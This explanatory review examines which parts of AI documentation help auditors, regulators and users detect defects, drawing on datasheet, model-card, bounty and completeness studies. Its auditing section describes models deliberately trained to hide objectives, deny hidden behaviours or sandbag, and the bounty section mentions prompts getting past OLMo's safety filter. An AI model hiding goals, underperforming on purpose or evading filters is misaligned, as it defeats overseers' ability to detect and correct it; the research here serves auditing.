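# Which parts of AI documentation help overseers catch problems

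## AI documents, their readers and what counts as catching a problem

AI documentation is what developers write to describe a dataset, a model or a finished system to people who did not build it. It usually covers what the system is for, where its data came from, how it did in tests and where it tends to fail. Researchers began proposing standard templates around 2018, and technology companies, model-sharing websites and lawmakers have since adopted versions of them.

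Much of the case for these documents is that they help oversight. An overseer is anyone outside the development team who checks a system, whether an auditor, a regulator or a downstream user. A downstream user is a person or organisation that builds on, buys or deploys a system someone else made. A defect is a fault in the system, its data or its use that an overseer would want corrected or disclosed. Detection happens when an overseer finds a defect that they would have missed or found later without the document. This standard is demanding because a document can be long, well written and popular with its readers without leading to any detection.

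Some parts of a document are also much more useful to overseers than others. A documentation item is one entry that can be answered on its own, such as intended use, data source or test results by group. A single card may hold one item that exposes a serious fault and ten that expose nothing, so asking whether documentation in general is good is too broad to tell us much.

### Five kinds of document

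The datasheet, also called a dataset card, describes how a dataset was made and what people should use it for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The dataset's creators write the datasheet by answering questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They state plain facts, such as the number of instances or the period of collection, and admit limitations, such as known errors in the data or tasks for which nobody should use it.

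The wording and placement of questions affect whether people answer them. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies, they found that teams were likely to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so they spread those questions across the stages of the work. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones whose answers could let a reader work it out.

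A model card does a similar job for one trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers fill in a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The core of the proposal is the quantitative section, which gives error rates separately for each relevant group of people and for combinations such as age with gender, because a good average can hide a failure on a small group. In a sample card for a smile detector, the share of "smiling" predictions that were wrong was much higher for older men than for any other group. The template is less strict about training data, allowing a minimal description when details "may not be possible to provide in practice".

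Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's composition. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer. They thought standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

"System card" has two meanings. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 documentation checklists, uses it for a document on a whole system, covering its components, interfaces and compliance with rules. Developers of the most capable models use it for a longer report, mainly on capability and safety tests, that they publish with a new model or product. This second meaning is the one that matters for the evidence on those developers. The easiest items to check in these reports are the test results together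 with their evaluation conditions, meaning the model version, settings, data, number of attempts and scoring that a reader needs to interpret or repeat a test.

In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's rules for catastrophic risks, covers the contents of these reports, redactions, and external review, including how reviewers are chosen and what they can access. A change in April 2026 allows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

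The last kind is the technical file that a regulator requires. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The readers are national authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that governments designate to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 11* page, which carries the wording as amended in July 2026, also allows smaller firms to use a simplified form. The minimum contents stand in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine points:

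1. A general description: intended purpose, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions, hardware, user interface, instructions for use.
2. Development: design choices and assumptions, architecture, the origin and labelling of the data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and testing, with test logs and with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
3. Functioning and limits, including accuracy for specific groups of people and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
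4. Why the performance metrics suit the system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's life.
7. The technical standards applied, or the solutions used in their place.
8. A copy of the declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system meets the law.
9. The plan and system for evaluating performance after the system goes on the market.

The notable additions, compared with a model card, are the logs, the signatures and the record of changes. An inspector can recalculate a reported figure from a log. The declaration in point 8, by contrast, gives a reader no new information about how well the system works.

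These requirements are not yet binding. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by the EU laws in Annex I. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 11. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that the rules will apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they start only if the systems' design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So there is no record of what inspectors find in compulsory Annex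 IV files, and there will not be one for some time.

### What each overseer can do

An auditor with access to the model, or sometimes only to its public interface, can run it on chosen inputs and check whether the results match the document. A regulator can demand records that outsiders never see, and can penalise a company that withholds them or lies. Most downstream users have neither power, but they can decline the product, or use it and monitor how it performs on their own cases.

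The same item is therefore more useful to some readers than to others. If a document reports accuracy by group, an auditor can try to reproduce the figures. A regulator with the test logs can trace them back to their source and perhaps compare them with a legal requirement. A hospital or an employer can't reproduce or trace the figures, but after a few months of use it may have enough cases of its own to notice that the real accuracy is lower than reported. A description of the training data may be very useful to an auditor who has the data but nearly useless to a buyer who does not.

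Few template designers seem to have written mainly for outside checkers. Arnold and colleagues coded the intended audiences of the checklists they reviewed as 61% developers, 16% decision makers, 13% compliance officers and 11% end users. Some of those developers are downstream users building on other people's models, so the figures overstate the neglect of outside checkers. Still, the coding scheme has no category for outside auditors. Yet *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) observes that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their primary evidence.

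Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make the related point that readers need different information because they have different decisions to make. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer, in their example, and mean little to an investor or a policymaker. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a body that publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients.)

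### From a filled-in item to a detected defect

An item can lead an overseer to detect a problem only if the developer fills it in accurately and the overseer reads it. The overseer also needs something to compare it with, whether a test, a log, a rule, or an earlier promise by the developer.

The need to compare a document with how a system is used is easy to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues included a sample card for a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores online comments for toxicity. One entry under intended use is "Not intended for fully automated moderation." If a forum deletes comments automatically based on the score, an overseer has to know that to recognize the misuse from this entry.

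Now suppose that a system has a defect, and that one item, honestly answered, would expose it. The chance of detection through that item is

P(detection) = P(present) × P(accurate | present) × P(read | present and accurate) × P(comparable | present, accurate and read)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so the multiplication holds even if the steps depend on one another. As an illustration, with numbers that come from no study, let developers fill in the item 40% of the time, let 70% of entries be accurate, let overseers read half of those, and let them have something to compare in half of the cases they read. The chance of detection is 7%.

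| Illustrative case | Calculation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Developers fill in the item every time | 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.175 |
| The same, but only 30% of the extra entries are accurate | (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.115 |
| Developers behave as at the start, but overseers always read the item and always have a comparison | 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 × 1 | 0.28 |

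Even when every expected item has an entry, more than four-fifths of these defects go undetected. The true share may be higher, because a developer who fills in an item only because a rule demands it will probably take less care than one who volunteered, and the third row shows how quickly that reduces the gain. In this example, getting existing items read and checked helps more than getting every blank filled, though the order could change with other numbers.

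The model omits the possibility that an overseer who has both the entry and the comparison misses the mismatch, as tired people sometimes do. The first factor should also describe developers whose systems have the defect. They may be the most inclined to leave the item blank, so an average completeness rate across all documents could be too high. For similar reasons, multiplying a rate from one study by a rate from another does not produce a measurement. False entries cause an error in the other direction, because the formula counts them as useless. An auditor who tests a system and finds that its documented accuracy is wrong has found a defect, and the false entry gave the auditor something to test. A blank can also be a lead, at least for a regulator who can ask why it is blank.

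Reading AI documentation is getting cheap. Yang and colleagues built PASTA, a tool that uses language models to compare a model card with five major policies in under two minutes, for about $3. Its scores for violations followed those of human experts fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But PASTA checks only what the developer wrote and does not test the system, so a plausible false entry would pass.

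### Ceremonial items

A ceremonial item satisfies a requirement or an expectation, but overseers would catch the same defects at the same time if no document included it.

The word comes from the sociology of organisations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many formal offices, policies and procedures when daily work often ignores them. They answered that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting the structures their society regards as proper. This legitimacy brings trust, money and protection from awkward questions, even if the structures do nothing for the work. For example, a company's econometric analyses may help to win over investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, they also let managers show that they had followed prudent procedures.

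Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to let their formal structure separate from their actual work, which they called decoupling, because close inspection would reveal the gap between the two. Goals become vague, and organisations report categories of activity instead of results. Hospitals, for example, report that they treat patients but give little information about cure rates. The AI equivalent would be an entry that reports a fairness review but gives no error rate for any group. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government offices often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because trust is more stable and less trouble than inspection. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and people who fill in a ceremonial item may be sincere.

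Their paper also predicts that ceremony will be greatest where an organisation's output is ambiguous, because outsiders then rely on proper form. When they can easily judge the output, as buyers can judge a car, they inspect it. By that reasoning, an item with a number that somebody can reproduce should be less likely to become ceremonial than a statement about values or process. The paper is theoretical, though, and ends with suggestions for studies but has no measurements of its own.

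Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* extends the suspicion to auditors. It describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power worried that an audit can meet a political demand for accountability simply by being carried out, and that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems rather than the work itself. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that an AI system's file has all nine Annex IV points may still have learned nothing about the system.

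### What documentation does besides detection

An item that doesn't help overseers detect problems may still be worth having, because writing it can lead developers to find and fix faults before any overseer sees them. Gebru and colleagues said that the main purpose of a datasheet for the people who write it is careful reflection, and they opposed automating the process for that reason. They wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while there was still time to change the plan. The first version of the toxicity classifier did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Mitchell and colleagues hoped that teams might find such biases earlier if model cards were a routine part of each launch.

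A little evidence suggests that writing documentation prompts reflection. The 12 practitioners who filled in PASTA's model card took 28 minutes on average, and said the work required effort but was valuable for thinking about their design. This self-report doesn't show that any system improved. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review of 37 proposed templates and 22 empirical studies, also includes accounts of a less thoughtful process. Practitioners short of time copied text from documents on other systems, left questions unanswered, or tried to reconstruct decisions long afterwards.

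Winecoff and Bogen list further uses for documents inside organisations, none of which requires an outside reader. Documents help teams with different expertise talk to each other, preserve knowledge when staff leave, and let people find and reuse datasets and models.

Deterrence and responsibility are harder to separate from detection. A manager who must sign and date a test report may be less willing to invent the results, and a regulator can see from the signature whom to ask if something goes wrong. But a signature deters only if the signer believes that someone might check. If overseers never have anything to compare the report with, a dishonest signer has little to fear, so the report becomes less useful for deterrence as well as detection. Responsibility depends less on checking, because a record that nobody read before an accident can still be used afterwards to establish who knew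 what. Such a record can also help the company, as Meyer and Rowan's managers discovered with their forecasts.

### Why the effect is hard to observe

Detection, as defined above, depends on what the overseer would have found without the item, which is hard to establish. The toxicity classifier's sample card shows the weakness on identity terms very clearly, but some users had already found and reported the problem. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues went on to measure how much worse such systems did on darker-skinned women. Documentation played no part in that discovery, and nobody knows whether a good model card would have led to it sooner.

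Simple comparisons between well-documented and badly documented systems do not show whether documentation helps overseers catch problems. Careful developers probably write better documents and also build better systems, so well-documented systems may have fewer reported faults because they have fewer faults to find. More reported faults could mean either worse systems or better-informed overseers. Auditors and regulators also seldom record which line of a document first made them suspicious.

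Winecoff and Bogen concluded that direct evidence that documentation improves governance is limited. For 26 of the 37 templates they reviewed, the only evaluation they list is a feasibility analysis, in which someone fills in the template for an example to show that it can work. Their other categories of evaluation are studies of practitioners, in the laboratory or at work, and studies of published documents. They have no category for studies of regulators or outside auditors doing their jobs.

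The existing evidence is indirect, and each kind addresses a different part of the problem. Experiments that give an item to some reviewers and withhold it from others come closest to showing what difference the item makes. Counts of what published documents contain measure how often developers fill in an item. Researchers measure accuracy by checking documents against the data and models they describe. In medicine, they can also compare the figures developers first reported with hospitals' records of later performance. Audits, inspections and enforcement cases show which records overseers used when they had the power to demand them. Outside reviews of frontier developers test whether experts with unusual access can find gaps in a system card or risk report. Incident post-mortems trace a known failure back to the items that could have given warning.

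## Experiments that vary what reviewers are given

The most direct way to learn whether a document helps reviewers catch problems is to give it to a random half of them and compare what the two halves find. Random assignment prevents differences between careful and careless developers from skewing the comparison. Researchers have seldom tried this with AI documentation, and the most relevant experiment had 23 participants.

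### A datasheet for a skewed face dataset

For *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) recruited people who worked with or were studying machine learning, with three and a half years of experience on average. All of them got the same task, in which a national jewellery chain plans to hide cameras at eye level in its stores. The chain wants a model that detects customers' faces, and hopes later to recognise repeat offenders and perhaps suspicious behaviour. Participants had about 25 minutes to look over some training images and plan how to use them while thinking aloud. Boyd did not tell them the study was about ethics.

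Boyd deliberately chose an unbalanced set of images, 171 photographs from a public collection of faces. About 71% appeared to show men and 24% women, and 89% appeared to show white people. A model trained on such a set may well do worse on the kinds of faces that are least common in it. All 23 participants received the images and the description of the job, and 11 of them, picked at random, also received a datasheet that answered the questions in Gebru and colleagues' template.

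Afterwards, Boyd interviewed everyone. She began with general questions, such as what a model trained on these images would be useful for, and ended by asking directly about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
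| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of 11 is 64% and four of 12 is 33%, which looks like a large effect. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. Eleven of the 23 participants spoke up unprompted. If the datasheet made no difference, those people would have spoken up in either group, and only the random draw decided how many of them held a datasheet. The probability that exactly k of them did is

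P(k) = C(11, k) × C(12, 11 − k) / C(23, 11)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 7 this is 330 × 495 / 1,352,078, or 0.121. The more lopsided splits in the same direction (8 to 11) bring the total to 0.150. The splits in the other direction that are no likelier than the observed one (0 to 3) bring it to 0.220. So the two-sided p-value is about 0.22. A useless datasheet would produce a gap this striking more than one time in five, and the result is suggestive at best. If the true rates really were 64% and 33%, a study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of showing it.

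One of the 11 people given the datasheet never opened it and never raised a problem, even when Boyd asked directly. Excluding that person gives seven of ten and a p-value of about 0.20, which barely strengthens the result. It also undermines the random assignment, because equally incurious people in the other group are still counted.

The result also calls for caution because Boyd coded the recordings alone and could see on the screen who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. The count includes only what people said, and Boyd points out that engineers without a datasheet may have noticed the same problems but thought them irrelevant to the task. Boyd also writes in the summary that the datasheet group noticed problems "earlier", but this can only mean before the interview,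 since Boyd did not trust the timings enough to compare them.

The interviews suggest that asking reviewers questions could be an alternative to giving them a datasheet, and it takes much less work than writing one. All eight people who had worked without a datasheet and raised no concerns named a problem once Boyd started asking questions, three of them before the direct question. But someone who has just heard the word "ethical" can offer a stock worry about face recognition without having found anything wrong with these images.

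### The answers that prompted a first concern

Seven of the people given a datasheet spoke up without being prompted. Four first did so while reading the datasheet, two while looking at the job description, and one while looking at the images.

Two of the four stopped at the answer about confidential data, where Boyd had written that the people who posted the photographs might not have expected this use and might have posted pictures of others without permission. The other two began to wonder about bias while reading about how the images got into the dataset. One of them reasoned that the data would share the photo-sharing site's demographics.

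In the datasheet, Boyd falsely described the sample as random and visually checked for "basic demographic representativeness", when it was skewed on purpose. One engineer highlighted that phrase and wondered how anyone had done the check, since image processing often has trouble with skin tones. The other approved of the random selection, then asked what range of people it covered. Evidently, an alert reader may still question an inaccurate description of a procedure, but a less alert one could just as easily have accepted it.

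Neither of these questions asks about ethics, but the template has another that does, on whether anything in the data could lead to unfair treatment. Boyd answered it with a plain warning that the images might not represent the population by skin colour, age and gender, and that users should add examples and check performance on dark skin, older adults and women. None of the four first concerns came at that warning. But the warning came well after the answers on consent and sampling, so anyone who had already raised a concern at those answers could not raise their first one at the warning. The experiment therefore shows that dry facts can be enough to prompt a concern, but not that they work better than warnings.

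Boyd had planted four problems in the job. The datasheet disclosed two of them, the demographic skew and the lack of consent from people in the photographs. It contained nothing about the other two, which were the privacy of shoppers and the danger of punishing people for crimes that a model merely predicts. Counting both groups and the interviews, Boyd lists 15 participants who raised the skew and nine who raised the privacy of people in the photographs, against five for the shoppers and one for predicted crime. (Boyd's breakdown by group gives slightly different totals.)

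More than half of the participants never saw the datasheet, so this pattern can't simply be credited to it. Five of the 11 people with the datasheet mentioned the skew unprompted, as did four of the 12 without it. That is almost no difference on the fault that the datasheet disclosed most plainly, perhaps because anyone who scrolled through the photographs could see it. The evidence that the datasheet helped looks stronger for consent, which reviewers couldn't judge from the photographs.

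One engineer was somewhat reassured that the datasheet existed at all, remarking that concerns about the data had perhaps already "been aired". That reassurance might have led a busier reader to stop looking for problems, but this engineer still read critically, spent longer on the ethical questions than anyone else, and asked how the creators knew that every image contained a face. If they had used an existing detector, it might have silently discarded the faces it failed to recognise.

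Another participant skipped through several answers, joking about not caring, then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people pictured. The answer was "No," and the participant admitted to "starting to feel uncomfortable". This is a good argument for keeping questions even when the honest answer is embarrassing.

The datasheet may also have affected decisions. Four people with the datasheet considered replacing the dataset, and nobody without it did, although one person without it considered abandoning the project. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference, but it deserves little weight because it is one of many comparisons the data allow and stands out only in hindsight.

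### Telling people where an AI system fails

Test results by group are the core of a model card. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested similar information in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with far more people than Boyd had. They recruited 225 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each 30 items to classify. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, while others labelled satellite images or identified birds.

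Within each task, a third of the workers had no help. Another third saw an AI's answer for each of the 30 items and were told that the AI was 90% accurate. The last third saw the same answers plus a short warning on ten items, such as that the model was 20% accurate for this type of instance. The researchers wrote the answers themselves instead of using a real AI, so that they could control the errors. They gave wrong answers to one of the 20 ordinary items, three of the five items of one type the AI was meant to be weak on, and four of the five items of another. The real accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%.

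| Task | Overall accuracy with AI and warnings | Accuracy on the items that carried warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Higher than people working alone, but below the AI's own 73% | No detectable difference |
| Satellite images | No detectable difference; people alone already scored about 90% | No detectable difference |
| Birds | Higher than people working alone, and above the AI's own 73% | Better than with the AI alone for woodpeckers, but not for wrens |

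The warnings did not improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the AI alone in any task. The significant gains, for reviews and birds, are over people with no AI, so they combine the effect of the warnings with the effect of the AI's answers. The clearest evidence for the warnings comes from the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without help, but many deferred to the AI's wrong answers, and the warning brought their accuracy back up.

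The failure on hotel reviews is more instructive. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time on some type of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A worker who reversed the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews and accepted it on the other 20 would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. On average, the workers scored below the 73% they would have got by always agreeing with the AI. The warnings were true and appeared directly beside the reviews they applied to, but Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they were not actionable enough. An accuracy figure for a group of items the AI handles poorly seems to help mainly when readers can work out the right answer themselves by looking harder.

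The paper also reports that people with warnings relied more on the AI for unflagged items. That was sensible in this experiment because the warnings covered every weak group. A real model card may omit some weak groups, and relying more on unflagged items would then hide faults, though nobody tested this. The workers' ratings of their trust in the AI did not change detectably, so asking readers how they feel about a document is a poor way to predict how they will use it.

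This was also an easier test than most overseers face. The researchers told the workers that the system had a weak spot, so the workers only had to catch individual wrong answers. They also saw the figure while they were deciding, whereas someone who reads a model card may not meet a relevant case until months later.

### Preferring a report and finding more with it

Most model cards mention no risks. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built a tool that drafts the missing section. The tool collects risks from the cards of similar models and from reports of real incidents, ties them to particular uses, ranks them and suggests remedies. The researchers then compared its reports with unusually full risk sections from existing cards.

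In their first study, 50 developers wrote an email asking a manager to approve a language model for use in hiring. They rated the tool's report higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40 out of 5) and for offering clear remedies (4.08 against 3.08). About three-quarters preferred it. Ratings for ease of understanding and relevance to the task did not differ significantly. These are all opinions about a document, and people may prefer a report because it is longer or better laid out.

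The second study comes closer to measuring use. In it, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for captioning photographs or subtitling speech. They first chose from short descriptions, then read about a real incident along with one of the two kinds of risk report, and could then choose again and explain why. Three of the researchers scored the explanations. With the tool's report, developers named significantly more risks and remedies, and designers named more risks. The media professionals' scores also rose, but not significantly, although 70% of them preferred the tool's report, compared with 58% of the developers, who knew most about AI.

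The study cannot show whether participants found defects, because Rao and colleagues planted none and chose pairs of models with comparable strengths and risks, so that neither was the right choice. A participant who copied three risks from a longer report would score better than one who copied two from a shorter one. The raters checked whether a risk was relevant to the task or the choice, not whether the model had the fault. This matters because the tool sometimes lists risks that the model does not have. In one case, it warned that a model could create misleading images when the model cannot create images.

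Many participants changed their minds after reading either kind of report, including 82% of developers given the tool's version and 76% of those given the ordinary card. Developers and media professionals also became less confident. The drop was somewhat larger with the tool's report, but the difference was not significant. Greater caution is probably good in a buyer who has been too trusting, but it doesn't show that the buyer has detected a problem, because a reader can also become more cautious about a sound model.

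### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors may have access to more than documents. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. The goal was to produce whatever reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and they have exploitable errors.

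Three of the four teams found the goal. They had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let researchers examine its internal activity. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find the goal. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and studying its internals.

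Training data helped, but this result doesn't show how much. Every team with the data also had the weights, and comparing three teams with one is weak evidence anyway, since the fourth may have been less lucky or less skilled. The data also described the defect, which a real developer's data is unlikely to do. The researchers had planted the goal partly by training the model on documents that described the reward models' errors, so a team that searched for the right words could more or less read the answer.

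Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried the same kind of search on a much larger scale, with 56 models and an AI agent as the auditor. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had been further trained not to admit it. In each run, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

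| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| A method of altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so the study doesn't show how much the data helped Marks and colleagues' teams. Its results do suggest that more access doesn't always lead to more detection. Tools that need the weights raised success from 40% to 47% on one of the easier kinds of model, made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and never matched the best tools that work without the weights. Models that had learned from written descriptions were generally easier to audit, which is another reason to think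 that Marks and colleagues' exercise was easier than a real audit would be.

In the table's second row, the condition closest to providing a document, the agent could read up to 50 accounts of how the model had behaved in earlier tests. It did slightly worse overall, but success rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on models that defer too readily to users, and fell from 60 of 64 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare. The earlier tests had concentrated on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them opportunities for sabotage, and the results seem to have drawn the agent's attention toward some behaviours and away from others. If people respond in the same way, a system card full of results on one kind of risk could make its readers worse at spotting another. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. They neglected a tool, could not separate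 useful evidence from the rest, or did not reach the right guess from what they saw.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares automated auditors given different resources, such as a real codebase or nothing extra, and also concludes that what they draw out of a model can depend on those resources. Access to the codebase did not always make the tests more realistic. When Grok tested DeepSeek for compliance with harmful requests, judges scored the realism of Grok's scenarios at 7.4 with the codebase and 7.8 without it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a blind exercise on models that deliberately underperform in tests, had only one auditing team, so it offers no comparison between teams with different access.

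### Judging flaws against a stated purpose

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from the institute and its safety partner judged the 200 reports submitted and paid out $7,400. A report had to be important, be well supported, and show that the model's behaviour contradicted its documentation.

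The organisers wrote a new model card for the event because benchmark scores alone would not have been enough. A score records how a model did on a test, but it does not commit the developer to any claim about what the model should be able to do or for whom. Language models also sometimes get things wrong, so a single bad answer may be just an expected failure. If a lawyer files a brief with invented cases in it, for example, nobody can say whether that is a flaw or part of the known error rate without a statement of what the developer intended.

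A tester can check a claim about a filter if the documentation states both what the claim covers and what standard the filter should meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a card says a filter blocks at least 95% of requests for a certain kind of harmful text. A tester who tries 20 such requests and gets one through hasn't shown that the claim is false, because a filter that blocks exactly 95% would let at least one through in 64% of such tests. Five getting through would be strong evidence against the claim, since that filter would let five or more through only about 0.3% of the time. This reasoning holds only if the tester didn't pick the 20 requests because they had already worked. The tester needs the 95% figure to judge whether five failures are too many, and the stated kind of request to know which failures count.

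The panel had to teach participants this distinction as it went along. It most often rejected reports for giving one example of a known weakness and no evidence of a systematic failure. One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that got past the safety filter and was annoyed when the panel refused them. He eventually produced systematic demonstrations, which earned him most of his $2,350. The system logged every prompt and response, so participants could not hide failed attempts. The panel's spot checks also caught several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

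The clearest effect of a single item came from a policy researcher. The model card was so broad that it seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up, and the panel ruled out that use with a sentence in the card. OLMo could still give bad legal advice to anyone who didn't read the card. The institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, which the participants had not seen, so the researcher had exposed a contradiction between two documents as well as a weakness in the model.

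The card also omitted how the safety filter handled harmful requests. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the filter was more permissive than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, whereas the panel had expected a guaranteed refusal. The participants could not see this arrangement, and McGregor and colleagues think that knowing about it might have helped them. A card for the model alone would have missed the fault, which lay in how the filter and the model worked together.

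The bounty is evidence that reviewers can use a statement of intended use to find flaws, but it didn't measure how much the statement helps, because no second group searched without the card. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with unachievable claims, which made violations easier to find than they would be in a card cautiously worded by a company's lawyers. The panel was also on the developer's side, and nobody independent checked its rejections. A developer who wants to avoid flaw reports could learn from the event that a vague card is hard to violate. McGregor and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is for developers to list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported.

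### Planted faults and stand-in overseers

In most of these studies, the researchers made sure there was a problem to find. All of Boyd's participants had the skewed images, and every model that Sheshadri and colleagues built had a hidden behaviour, so neither study measured how often readers would raise a false alarm over a sound dataset or an honest model. A datasheet that made engineers uneasy about everything would have done just as well in Boyd's count, but the false alarms would be a problem for a regulator who has hundreds of files to review. The hackers and the auditing teams also knew they were looking for faults, and the hackers had money at stake, so they had more reason to persist than an inspector opening a routine file.

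None of these experiments tested regulatory inspectors. The participants were engineers, online workers, designers, media professionals, hackers, AI researchers and an AI agent. Boyd's engineers were deciding whether to build on somebody else's data, and Rao and colleagues' participants were choosing a model somebody else had built, so both groups are reasonable stand-ins for downstream users. They represent inspectors poorly, because an inspector reads to decide whether a company has met a legal duty, may know less about machine learning, and can demand the records behind an answer that looks wrong.

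The auditing exercise has a different gap, which is that no team had only a written summary of the training data. A team with the data can follow up each clue with a new search, while the reader of a datasheet has only what its writer thought to include. Marks and colleagues' fourth team had neither the data nor a summary of it. A fifth team, given only an honest summary, could have tested how much of the data's value a summary preserves. This matters in practice because outside auditors often complain that they lack access to training data.

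## Counts of what model cards and dataset cards contain

Researchers have collected thousands of model cards and dataset cards and counted the sections developers filled in. These completeness studies estimate only how often an item is present, which is the first factor in the detection formula.

Most of these counts use cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Each upload can include a README file, which the site displays as its card. The site suggests a template but does not enforce it. Researchers download the cards, match each section to a heading in the template, and calculate the share of cards with text under each heading. Then they sort the text by topic, either by hand or with software that groups similar sentences.

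Sections are hard to match across cards because their names vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the cards it examined, including 97 for usage information. Researchers therefore often search for keywords, which produces false hits. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) read 243 Hugging Face cards that their keywords had flagged as discussing ethics, and 88 (36%) did not. "Disclaimer" often came from a note explaining that Hugging Face staff had written the card, and "private" from a mention of an unreleased dataset. Gao and colleagues dropped both words, but few of the other counts include a similar check for false hits.

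### Which sections developers fill in

The largest detailed study is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 (42.8%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
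| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The share of cards with a training section overstates how many describe their training data. Only 32.7% of those sections contained any information about the data, so about a quarter of all cards did. The most common subject was hyperparameters, the settings that control the training process, such as the number of passes through the data.

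Results were discussed in 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. This is probably an undercount, because Liang and colleagues removed tables before analysing the text, and developers often put results in tables. The results they found were mostly averages over a whole test set, not results by group.

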